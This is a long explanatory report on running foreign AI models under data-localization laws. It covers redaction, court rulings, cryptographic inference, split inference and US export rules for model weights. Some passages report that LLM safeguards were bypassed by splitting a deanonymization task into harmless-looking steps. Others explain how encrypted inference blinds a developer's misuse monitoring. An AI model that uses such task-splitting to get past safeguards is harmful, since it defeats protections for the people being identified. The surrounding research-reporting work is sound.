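4. A member of staff or a local language model looks for indirect identifiers, which reveal a person only in combination with other information. The phrase about harbor pilots contains no name or number, but a web search might find her in minutes.
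5. The hospital stores the table of codes at home and sends the rest of the note abroad.
6. When the summary comes back, the software puts the names back in.

The foreign model receives this version:

> PATIENT-1, aged 65, does physical work. On day 0 she reported chest pain on exertion. Her troponin was normal. She takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation. Her brother, RELATIVE-1, died of a heart attack at 52.

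The summary will probably be as good as before, but advice based on the note may be worse. Apixaban makes bleeding more dangerous, and harbor pilots board moving ships by rope ladder. The model is less likely to warn the doctor about falls if the note says "physical work" instead of "harbor pilot". The hospital gets worse output whenever an identifying detail it hides is also medically relevant, which is common with rare diseases and unusual jobs.

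The developer gives up almost nothing, since it serves the hospital like any other customer and never receives the names.

### When pseudonymized data is personal data

Whether the GDPR still covers the note after redaction depends partly on who receives it. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they were owed compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

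In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (September 4, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside a lower court's ruling in favor of the Single Resolution Board, but it did not accept the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that pseudonymized data is always personal. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* explains that the data's status depends on whether the recipient could identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The same comment can therefore be personal data when the board holds it but not when Deloitte does.

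The duty to inform people, however, applies even if the recipient can't identify them. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the court assessed this duty from the viewpoint of the organization that collects the data, at the time of collection. The hospital in Brest should therefore name the model's developer, or at least the category of recipient, in its privacy notice, even if the developer could never identify PATIENT-1.

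The court did not decide whether the GDPR's transfer rules apply to data that only the sender can link to a person. A hospital could argue that they don't, because the recipient abroad holds no personal data. A regulator could reply that the hospital makes the transfer and that the data is still personal for the hospital, as it was for the board. It is safer to keep a transfer route, such as standard contractual clauses, and treat redaction as extra protection. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data as the GDPR does.

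In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the recipient-based test into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, because it went further than the court had and would narrow the concept of personal data. Unless lawmakers adopt the change, the court's judgment remains the authority.

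Other countries define protected data differently. China's law exempts anonymized information but not de-identified information, which someone could link to a person again with additional data. A Chinese hospital that kept a table of codes would therefore probably still have to count its patients toward the 10,000 threshold. The Emirates' law defines health information by its medical nature rather than by whether it identifies anyone, so it may prohibit a Dubai hospital from sending even a well-redacted note abroad.

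### How well language models re-identify people

The European test of whether someone can be identified from data depends on technology. Under the GDPR's preamble, organizations should consider the cost of doing so, the time it would take and the tools available. All three have changed since language models became able to identify people by piecing together clues.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave language models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and using it cost roughly a hundredth as much as using human investigators. Common anonymization tools did not prevent this, because the clues were often in ordinary remarks and turns of phrase. Knowing someone's city and income shortens the list of people they could be, even though it doesn't reveal their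 name.

In *DIRI* (2024), Morris, Campion and colleagues removed identifying details from medical notes with several tools, then had a language model try to match the redacted notes to patients. Even after the most effective tool had masked every identifier it found, the model re-identified 9% of the notes. Someone inside a hospital can compare a note with the hospital's own patient data, but a foreign developer normally can't, so 9% probably overestimates the share of notes a developer could re-identify.

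Experiments from 2026 are closer to that position because the attackers used public information. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with professionals about their use of AI. When Tianshi Li gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to ordinary language models with web search, the models linked six to specific scientific publications (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). The models' safeguards did not stop this because Li split the work into harmless-looking steps.

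Lermen, Paleka and colleagues then automated such attacks in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their software extracts clues from a person's writing, searches a large set of profiles for likely matches and has a language model compare the best candidates. In their most successful test, 90% of the matches it claimed were correct, and it found 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

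Scientists and frequent posters leave far more public traces than most patients do, so these rates don't apply to clinical notes. A patient's blood test results are hard to match with anything on the web. The risk is mostly in notes like Jeanne Kerbrat's first version, which mention a job or a newsworthy accident alongside the medical facts. A hospital can test its redaction by asking a strong model at home to identify the patients in a sample of redacted notes.

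These results also weaken the legal argument. If a search that once took an investigator days now costs a few dollars, it is easier to argue that the search is a means "reasonably likely" to be used, and a developer of language models has the best tools for it. Combining redaction with zero data retention gives the hospital a better case, because a developer that doesn't keep the text or let employees read it has little opportunity to identify anyone.

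### A local model that consults a remote one

The hospital can leave the record unedited and have a small model on its own machines read all of it. The small model writes a question that contains no private details, sends it to the frontier model and combines the reply with the patient's details from the record. For Kerbrat, the question might be which causes a doctor should consider when a woman in her sixties has chest pain on exertion and normal troponin.

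Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues tested this design in *PAPILLON* (2024). They collected real chatbot requests that contained personal information, and tuned the instructions that told the local model how to rewrite them. Their best version kept answer quality high on 85.5% of requests but still leaked 7.5% of the private details to the remote model. If details in clinical notes leaked at the same rate, a hospital that sent a thousand notes a day, each with ten private details, would leak about 750 details a day.

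Better instructions improved on these figures within a year. *GEPA* (Agrawal et al., 2025) used the same benchmark to test software that rewrites a model's instructions after reviewing its mistakes. With Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, the software raised a combined score for quality and privacy from about 81 to about 92 out of 100. However, a hospital could not tell from the combined score how many patients' details would still be sent outside it.

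Narayan, Biderman and colleagues designed *Minions* (2025) to save money on long documents by splitting the work between a small local model and a remote one. In the simple version, the two models exchange messages, and only the local one reads the document. This cut the cost of the remote model by a factor of about 30 but achieved only 87% of its performance, because the small model had trouble with long texts and multi-step instructions. In the improved version, the remote model breaks the task into small jobs, and the local model carries them out on short pieces of the document. This version achieved 97.9% of the remote model's performance and cut the cost by a factor of 5.7. The tests covered financial reports, scientific papers and long medical records.

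The local model in *Minions* sends back whatever the remote model needs, including facts about the patient, and the study aimed to reduce costs rather than leaks. A hospital that removed those facts to get full privacy would presumably get lower quality than 97.9%.

In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Interaction with Socratic Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Bae, Kim and colleagues have the remote model work first. It receives only a general question and returns a plan and a list of things to look up. A local model then follows the plan using the private records. On a test about long personal conversations, a local model with only a billion weights scored up to 7.1 percentage points higher with GPT-4o's plans than GPT-4o did alone. This is encouraging for tasks where the hard part is knowing what to look for. The method helps less when the hard part is interpreting the records, as in a puzzling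 diagnosis, because the weaker local model has to do that.

The models in most of these studies are now old, and a hospital could run much better ones locally. Better local models would improve the arrangement but also reduce the need for it, because a model that can read a complicated history, remove everything private and ask an expert-level question may be able to answer most of the questions itself.

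This arrangement can meet a local-processing rule while the developer's weights stay abroad, but only if the small model never sends protected data out of the country. Under the Emirates' law, forwarding even one test result could be a breach, so a Dubai hospital would need to let the small model send only questions from an approved list or have staff check each question before it is sent.

The hospital pays to run the local model and accepts weaker answers. When a customer cuts its remote costs by a factor of 5.7, the developer's income from that customer falls by the same factor. The developer also sees only fragments of each task, which makes misuse harder to recognize, because an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent questions would look much like a careful hospital.

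### A shared regional hub

The remaining arrangements change the law that applies to the data rather than the data itself. In a shared regional hub, several countries agree to let their data go to a data center in one of them. The EU already works this way for personal data, so a model in Dublin can serve a hospital in Lyon without a separate legal route for the transfer.

A hub meets a conditional-transfer rule if the participating countries recognize one another's data protection. It meets a storage-only or local-processing rule only if the law treats the whole region as domestic. The Emirates' health data law refers only to the country itself, so a hub in Saudi Arabia or Bahrain would need an exception from the health authorities. Hubs are particularly useful for countries with no accelerators to rent.

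The customer gives up some control, since the host country's police, power grid and courts can all affect the service. An American developer using a regional hub still has to send its weights abroad, but one foreign copy can replace a dozen. Only a developer based in the region avoids exporting its weights, as a French company could by serving the whole EU from France.

### A data embassy near the weights

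A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, where the host country lets another country's law govern the data. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state databases, such as its population and land registers, in a government data center in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter Estonia's part without permission. Estonia wanted its government to keep working if an invasion or cyberattack destroyed the originals, so the embassy was designed for storage, not for AI.

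A country might be able to use the same arrangement to bring its data to a model. The UAE, for example, could rent a hall in Virginia, next to an American developer's data center, and the United States could agree that Emirati law would govern it. The UAE would also have to amend its health data law, or grant an exception, so that the hall counted as home territory.

If the hall contained only storage, every prompt would have to leave it to reach the model, and American law would govern the processing. If the hall contained the accelerators, the data would stay under Emirati law, but the developer would have to load its weights onto machines in a room that American police could not freely search. The weights would still be in Virginia, but they would lose part of the legal protection that made Virginia safe. The developer could reduce the risk by having its own staff run the machines.

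As the host country, the United States would also have to give up its power to search a building on its own soil or issue court orders for it. That is a large concession to make so that a foreign hospital can have its paperwork processed there. Estonia's agreement was easier because it involved two friendly EU members and a modest set of backups.

Saudi Arabia has proposed the most ambitious version of the idea, a Global AI Hub Law that would create three kinds of hub. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) reports that the communications regulator published the draft for consultation on April 14, 2025. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), only the foreign "guest country" would operate a private hub. In an extended hub, a company would operate the data center under an agreement with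 the guest country. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a foreign country designated by the Saudi government.

The draft does not appear to have become law. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a post by the data center contractor Introl, gave early 2026 as the expected date for the final text. But Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, a blog post from June 2026, described the draft as still under review. Neither is a strong source, so anyone planning to rely on the law would need to check the Saudi official gazette. The law would take effect 60 days after it is published there.

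If adopted, the Saudi draft would add another foreign copy of an American developer's weights rather than keep them at home. It would bring foreign data to Saudi Arabia, and the accelerators and weights would have to be there too. A country without its own data centers might benefit, because its hospitals could use a model in Saudi Arabia under their own country's law.

### Demands that none of these arrangements can meet

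The table shows which kinds of localization rule each arrangement can satisfy.

| Arrangement | Local-copy rule | Storage-only rule | Conditional-transfer rule | Local-processing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Yes | Yes, if no feature, cache or safety system stores data abroad | Yes, with a legal route | No |
| Redaction | Yes | Yes, if the law does not cover the redacted text or the provider stores nothing | Yes, preferably with a legal route | Only if the law does not cover the redacted text |
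| Local model that consults a remote one | Yes | Yes, on the same conditions as redaction | Yes, preferably with a legal route | Only if no protected data leaves |
| Regional hub | Yes, with a copy at home | Only if the law counts the region as home | Yes, if the countries recognize one another's protection | Only if the law counts the region as home |
| Data embassy | Yes, with a copy at home | Only if the law counts the embassy as home | Yes, if the law accepts the embassy | Only if the law counts the embassy as home and the accelerators are inside it |

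None of these methods satisfies a strict local-processing rule if the frontier model has to read the protected record itself and the law treats no foreign location as domestic. For example, a radiologist who wants the best model's opinion on a complete patient history cannot replace the history with a general question. These methods also don't satisfy rules about where equipment must be located. Level 2 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require a provider's infrastructure to be in the EU, no matter how little data left the EU.

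These measures also cannot keep a model running after its developer or the developer's government withdraws it. Redaction doesn't help a ministry that fears another episode like the one in June 2026, because the accelerators running the model are still under foreign control. Nor does it help a warship or a clinic that has to work without a connection. A customer who wants to own, inspect or retrain the model needs the weights themselves.

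Finally, the operator of the remote accelerators can read any text that reaches them. Zero data retention limits how long the operator can read it, and redaction limits what the operator can learn from it. A defense ministry that wants to hide even its questions needs the remote accelerators to compute on data that the operator cannot read.

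## Keeping the weights home by computing on encrypted or partly processed data

A defense ministry that wants to hide its questions from a model's developer has two cryptographic options, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation. Both allow machines to compute on data that their operators can't read, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. Split inference is much faster. The ministry runs the model's first layers and sends the developer the resulting numbers instead of text, but the developer can often turn those numbers back into text.

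### Adding numbers without seeing them

Homomorphic encryption scrambles numbers in such a way that arithmetic on them still works. In a toy version, a hospital picks a secret key, 1,009, and hides each number by adding a random multiple of the key:

- 6 becomes 6 + 37 × 1,009 = 37,339
- 3 becomes 3 + 52 × 1,009 = 52,471

The provider abroad receives 37,339 and 52,471, adds them and returns 89,810. The hospital divides this by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, which is 9, the sum of 6 and 3. The provider can also apply its weights. If they are 2 and 5, it returns 2 × 37,339 + 5 × 52,471 = 337,033. The hospital again divides by 1,009 and gets a remainder of 27, which equals 2 × 6 + 5 × 3. The hospital needs only its key to read the result, and the weights never leave the provider.

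This toy scheme is easy to break, so real schemes also add a little random noise to each number. The noise grows with every operation until the answer can no longer be recovered. Most research on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and computes on all of them at once. The customer holds the key, and the provider keeps its weights in readable form on its own server. Unlike hardware isolation, encrypted computation does not require anyone to trust a chip maker.

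### Why language models are slow under encryption

CKKS can only add and multiply. That suits the layers that multiply inputs by weights, but a model also has nonlinear steps, such as the exponentials and division that attention uses to turn scores into proportions. The provider has to approximate these steps with long series of additions and multiplications. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that a few unusually large values inside the model make this harder, because the approximation has to work over a wider range. The paper narrows the range by adding extra tokens at the start of the prompt and spreading the large values over many numbers.

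A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, 13 in the system that Kanpak and Unat (2026) describe in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. The provider must then refresh the ciphertext. This step, called bootstrapping, takes 0.37 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Kanpak and Unat tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million weights. Even after optimization, each output token took 544 seconds and needed 1,072 bootstraps, which took up roughly 395 of those seconds.

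Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *ROSETTA* that nonlinear steps take more than 70% of the time needed to generate a token. Their method switches to a second encryption scheme for steps such as division, so the provider can look up the answer in a table without seeing which entry it used. This cut the time for a division on an ordinary processor from more than 40 seconds to about 5.

Generating text one token at a time can also leave most of a ciphertext empty. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), each ciphertext has room for 32,768 numbers, but Llama-3-8B uses only 4,096 for each token. *Cachemir* fills the remaining seven-eighths with copies of the input, which reduces the number of slow rearrangements.

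The provider also has to feed each new token back into the model without knowing what it is. The customer can decrypt the scores, pick the token and send it back encrypted, but Kanpak and Unat found that generating 16 tokens with GPT-2 small this way would keep the customer online for 4.7 hours. In their own system, the provider picks the token under encryption, so the customer can go offline until the answer is ready. But the provider then has to process every token in the vocabulary, because it can't see which one has the highest score.

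### The fastest results

*SoK*, a 2026 survey by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, counts 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion weights under the CKKS homomorphic encryption scheme. Only a fifth of the implementations both use an unmodified model and encrypt the whole prompt.

Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster. A 2025 system took about ten minutes on an A100 GPU to run an encrypted computation with BERT-Base, a small model that classifies text but does not write it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same computation on one A100 in 25 seconds, and its software automatically plans how to divide the work among several GPUs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs Llama-3-8B under encryption on only one GPU.

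The table lists prompt processing time and time per output token separately. A dash marks a stage that the comparison leaves out. The last row is calculated from the time an A100 needs to read 16 GB of weights.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Prompt | Each output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 4,630 s | 544 s |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | – | 311–407 s |
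| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | – | 97 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 s for 128 tokens | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s for 128 private tokens | – |
| Park and colleagues, paper | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s, with 128 tokens encrypted | 33 s |
| Park and colleagues, slides | Llama, 7 or 8 billion weights | 8 RTX 5090 | 15 s, with 128 tokens encrypted | 1 s |
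| Ordinary inference | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | – | 0.008 s at best |

At the speed reported in *Cachemir*, encryption makes the model about 12,000 times slower, so a 500-token summary would take more than 13 hours instead of about four seconds. The survey by Al Badawi and colleagues similarly puts the slowdown at roughly four orders of magnitude. The survey was written mostly by employees of Duality, which sells homomorphic encryption, yet it concludes that encrypted inference is still impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer.

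Even 97 seconds may be an underestimate. When Yu, Ding and colleagues reimplemented the *Cachemir* method on the same type of GPU, each token took between 8 and 10 minutes. Both teams got their figures by adding up the times for separate parts of the model. The encoded weights also fill hundreds of gigabytes, while an A100 has 80 GB of memory, so a full run would need several GPUs or constant reloading.

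The one-second figure comes from conference slides by Park, Park and colleagues on the same project as their paper. That speed is 33 times the paper's result. Newer GPUs account for only a small part of the difference, since an RTX 5090 performs about 2.5 times as many integer operations per second as an RTX 4090, and the slides include no explanation for the rest. At one second per token, a 500-token summary would take less than nine minutes, which is acceptable for work that can run overnight.

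However, the system encrypts only the last 128 tokens of the prompt and leaves the rest readable. That is enough for a private question about a public document, but not for a 10,000-token patient history that is almost entirely private.

Frontier models are also much larger. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as Llama-3-8B. In ordinary inference, Kimi K3 saves time by using only a few of its experts for each token. A provider that can't see the token can't tell which experts to use, so it has to run all of them unless the customer helps to choose. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one second per token would become almost six minutes, and 97 seconds would become more than nine hours.

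### Giving the customer the hard steps

The nonlinear steps are slow only under encryption, so the customer can run them on decrypted data. *Inference*, a documentation page from the encryption company Zama, describes such a design. The provider multiplies encrypted numbers by its weights. The customer's machine decrypts each result, performs attention and the other nonlinear steps, and encrypts the numbers again for the next layer. For a Llama model with a billion weights, the two sides exchange about 18 MB per token.

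Distance makes this slow. The model has 16 layers, and each needs about four exchanges. A round trip between Dubai and Virginia takes at least 110 milliseconds, so 64 exchanges would add at least seven seconds to every token.

The developer also risks exposing its weights, because the customer sees the inputs and outputs of each multiplication. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, about 2,048 independent input-output pairs are enough to solve for the weights with school algebra, apart from rounding errors. One long document could supply them. Without further protection, a patient customer could reconstruct most of the weights even though the weight files stayed in their home country.

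*CipherGenome* (2026) shows how much speed a hybrid can gain. It keeps 29 GB of a genetics model's expert weights on the server, while the customer uses a GPU with a few gigabytes of memory. Processing a window of 1,024 tokens takes 5 to 7 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds without encryption. But the test measured whole windows and did not include the slow process of writing an answer token by token.

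In all of these systems, the developer also loses the ability to monitor misuse. Anthropic retains prompts sent to its most capable models for this purpose. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes screening encrypted prompts for jailbreaks, but if only the customer has the key, the provider can't read the result. The provider could still erase a forbidden answer by multiplying it by an encrypted zero, but it would not know that it had done so and could not investigate the customer.

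### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Many protocols split each number into random-looking shares. In the simplest version, which *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes, the shares add up to the secret. Suppose that numbers start again from zero at 100, so that 106 counts as 6. A hospital can then split 6 and 3 between two servers:

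| | Server A | Server B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 6 | 83 | 23 | 106, which counts as 6 |
| Shares of 3 | 58 | 45 | 103, which counts as 3 |
| Each server adds its shares | 141, which counts as 41 | 68 | 109, which counts as 9 |

The operator of server A sees 83 and 58, which are compatible with any two secrets from 0 to 99. Each server can add its shares without contacting the other. But multiplying the secrets requires products such as 83 × 45, which combine a share from each server. The servers have to exchange disguised messages to compute these products, and a nonlinear step can take many rounds.

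If the hospital and the developer are the two parties, the weights stay with the developer, and, as *From Models to Services* (2026) notes, the customer learns nothing about them. Alternatively, the hospital can split its text, and the developer its weights, among servers run by different organizations. A single share of the weights is useless, but operators who combined their shares would have the whole model.

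PUMA, a three-server system, was the first to run a model with 7 billion weights, and it needed about five minutes per token. The servers exchanged about 1.8 GB to produce one token from an eight-token prompt, and another 2 GB for the next token. BumbleBee later ran a model of the same size with only two parties. According to *From Models to Services*, most tests of cryptographic inference still use much smaller models, about the size of BERT.

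On a 100-gigabit link, which carries 2 GB in 0.16 seconds, the main obstacle between continents is delay rather than the amount of data, because the servers have to wait for each other in every round. *Beyond Latency* (2026) compares round trips of 0.02 milliseconds inside a data center with 70 milliseconds over a long-distance network, 3,500 times as long. If a protocol needed 20 rounds in each of a model's 32 layers, waiting alone would add 70 seconds to every token between Dubai and Virginia.

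Published speeds for long-distance networks may therefore not apply to a foreign model. *FuseFSS* (2026), which uses two servers with one GPU each, assumes a delay of 4 milliseconds for such a network. Light travels about 800 km through fiber in that time, far enough to link two European cities but not to cross the Atlantic.

Adding parties also slows the computation, even without network delay. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the running time of a small neural network from less than a second to several seconds. *CryptoGen* (2026) combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption and keeps the key-value cache encrypted between tokens. This made each step 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast as in an older system that reprocessed the whole text for each token.

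Secret sharing protects the hospital only if the operators do not collude, because two operators who pool their shares can add them up and read everything. *Beyond Latency* points out that collusion is hard to rule out when all the servers are in one place and perhaps under one provider's control, although the protocols run fastest there. A ministry could insist on running one of the servers at home, but it would then face the intercontinental delay and hold a share of the weights. If the hospital and the developer are the only parties, neither has a reason to collude, because doing so would reveal its own secrets to the other.

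### Split inference

In split inference, the hospital runs the model's first layers on its own GPU and sends the developer the resulting activations, a list of numbers for each token. The developer runs the remaining layers. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system in which the customer also performs the final step, turning numbers back into words, so readable text never crosses the network.

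This is much faster than the cryptographic methods because the GPUs do ordinary arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. Each pass through the model requires one round trip and produces an average of 1.2 to 1.3 tokens, because Cunningham's system predicts ahead. The delay between Dubai and Virginia would limit the system to about 11 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The method also works with large models. In 2022, Petals, a volunteer project, divided the layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, among computers on the internet and generated about one token per second.

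Activations depend entirely on the text, even though they look like random numbers. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that different inputs almost certainly produce different activations. Someone who knows the first layers can therefore search for the text that produces the activations they received. The developer is well placed to do this because it made those layers.

Attackers have faster ways to recover a prompt than testing every possible one, which would take far too long. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can recover the text one position at a time, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) does. The attack in *What Does the Server See?* starts with a guess in numerical form and adjusts it until the first layers produce the activations that the server received. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large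 Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) trains a separate model on examples of text and the activations they produce.

Cunningham's own test attack recovered about 59% of the tokens when the customer ran two layers, and about 35% when it ran eight. The 35% figure measures only one attack, and a better one may recover more. In March 2025, *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* still called it an open question whether such attacks were a real threat, since earlier methods did badly on long prompts. Four months later, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reported recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from deep inside a model, in a study that included medical dialogues. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) reconstructed the model's answers as well as the prompts.

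The hospital could add random noise to the activations before sending them, but this makes the answers worse. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* found that attackers could recover text similar in meaning to the original even when the noise made the model's output significantly worse. Noise strong enough to hide a patient's diagnosis would probably make the answer useless.

Running more layers locally protects the text slightly more but sends more of the model abroad. Eight of Kimi K3's 93 layers contain roughly 200 billion weights. A thief could not run the model with those alone, but a developer that refuses to export its weights is unlikely to export even a twelfth of them. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes that systems that distribute a model among clients mostly use open models for this reason.

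### How the three techniques compare

| | Privacy of the text | Speed | Largest model shown | Weights exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Strong, if the customer alone holds the key | From 1 second to several minutes per token at 7 to 8 billion weights | 8 billion weights | None, but some hybrids let the customer work them out |
| Secure multi-party computation | Strong, if the parties do not collude | About 5 minutes per token with three servers close together | 7 billion weights | None if the developer is one of two parties, otherwise shares of all of them |
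| Split inference | Weak against a developer that knows the first layers | Close to ordinary inference, plus a round trip for each pass | 176 billion weights | The layers that the customer runs |

### Whether protected data still counts as exported

On one of two possible readings of the GDPR, sending ciphertext abroad is still a transfer of personal data, because the hospital can decrypt it, but encryption helps to make the transfer lawful. The EDPB supports this reading in its recommendations on extra safeguards for transfers, where it accepts strong encryption as effective if the keys stay with the sender or with a trusted body in Europe or in a country with an adequacy decision. When the board consulted on those recommendations, Duality asked it to state explicitly that processing fully encrypted data abroad is also permissible.

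On the other reading, the argument from *EDPS v SRB* also applies to ciphertext, which may not be personal data for a recipient without the key. This question is still open, as it is for pseudonymized text, but a hospital can avoid the dispute by signing standard contractual clauses anyway.

Some critics thought the EDPB's 2020 draft was much stricter. According to an article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, the draft prohibited transfers to countries without adequate protection unless nobody there, including the recipient, could read the data. Under that interpretation, homomorphic encryption would be one of the few lawful ways to use a model in such a country.

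A local-processing rule is harder to satisfy. Under the Emirates' health data law, a supplier abroad that multiplies encrypted test results by its weights is arguably processing health data, because encryption does not change what a test result is about. The supplier could argue that numbers nobody abroad can read are not health data, but a Dubai hospital would need a written answer from the health authority before relying on that argument. In China, encrypted records would probably still count toward the export thresholds, as pseudonymized ones would.

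The argument that nothing has been exported is strongest for secret shares, if one share stays in the country. A share of 83 reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has, while ciphertext is safe only as long as nobody breaks the encryption. A regulator could still object that the servers process the data jointly and that their shares together reveal it. The EDPB accepts split processing as a safeguard only if, among other conditions, the processors are in different jurisdictions and the protocol is secure even against parties that actively cheat. PUMA would not qualify, because it assumes that all three servers follow the protocol.

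A developer that receives activations instead of text still has the weights it needs to recover the prompt, and published attacks show how to do it. A contract that forbids reconstruction helps, but a regulator could easily conclude that such an attack is a means "reasonably likely" to be used. A hospital should therefore treat activations like the patient's file, and should not send them abroad if a rule forbids sending the file.

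## Whether export rules let the weights leave

A hospital in Dubai that can't send its records abroad needs a copy of the model in the Emirates, but the developer's government may forbid exporting one. Neither government has to accommodate the other's law, so if the export is forbidden, the hospital can't lawfully use the model unless one of them grants an exception.

For an American model, the main law is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

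### Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers

The regulations distinguish three ways in which a copy of the weights can move.

- An export sends the weights out of the United States, for example from Virginia to Dubai.
- A re-export sends them from one foreign country to another, as when the developer puts a backup copy in Bahrain.
- An in-country transfer changes the user or the use within one foreign country. If the developer hands its Dubai copy to an Emirati cloud company, the weights may not move at all, but this is still a transfer.

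Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export". A developer with foreign engineers may therefore need a license even if it sends nothing abroad.

Exporting software has long included sending code abroad and offering it for download there, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The regulations generally do not treat sending end-to-end encrypted software or technology as an export, but they restrict giving someone abroad the means to decrypt it. Weights must be decrypted for inference, so this exemption does little for a working copy abroad.

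### The license requirement of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first created a license requirement specifically for weights in January 2025, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS argued that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly, and that some risk existed even in allied countries with strong export controls. But it also accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it tried to control where copies went and who held them.

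The rule covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token of training text, so a model with 500 billion active weights would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put the threshold at about twice the number of operations used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule did not affect any existing model.

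Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. A company that turned an open model into a closed one came under the rule only if its extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Adapting an open model to a hospital's records would normally take far less than that.

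The rule required a license to export or re-export covered models to any country, or to transfer them within one. BIS would normally refuse the license if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside 19 places: the United States, ten EU countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

An exception let companies from the listed places receive weights without a license almost anywhere outside China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the copy of the rule in the AGORA database of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The data center had to meet security standards covering chips and data, AI-specific cyber security and personnel.

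The operator's nationality therefore mattered more than the location. An American or British cloud company could have run a covered model in Dubai without a license, while an Emirati company there probably could not have gotten a license. A Polish company would have had the same problem in Warsaw, because Poland was not on the list. The rule left inference residency possible but blocked most of the world's customers from model sovereignty and operational sovereignty over the accelerators.

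A developer could not avoid the rule by training abroad, because the rule also covered weights produced on US-controlled chips in other countries. This included the weights of foreign-made models that someone had trained further or compressed.

BIS wrote that customers could still reach even the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". A developer that kept its weights in Virginia could serve the hospital in Dubai remotely, as before.

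### A rule that nobody enforced

The rule required companies to comply from May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The license requirement for weights never took practical effect.

It remained law. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded on May 12, 2026, that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to submit a rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect.

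The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the department had given its staff a definite instruction that suspended other people's legal duties. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, so the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

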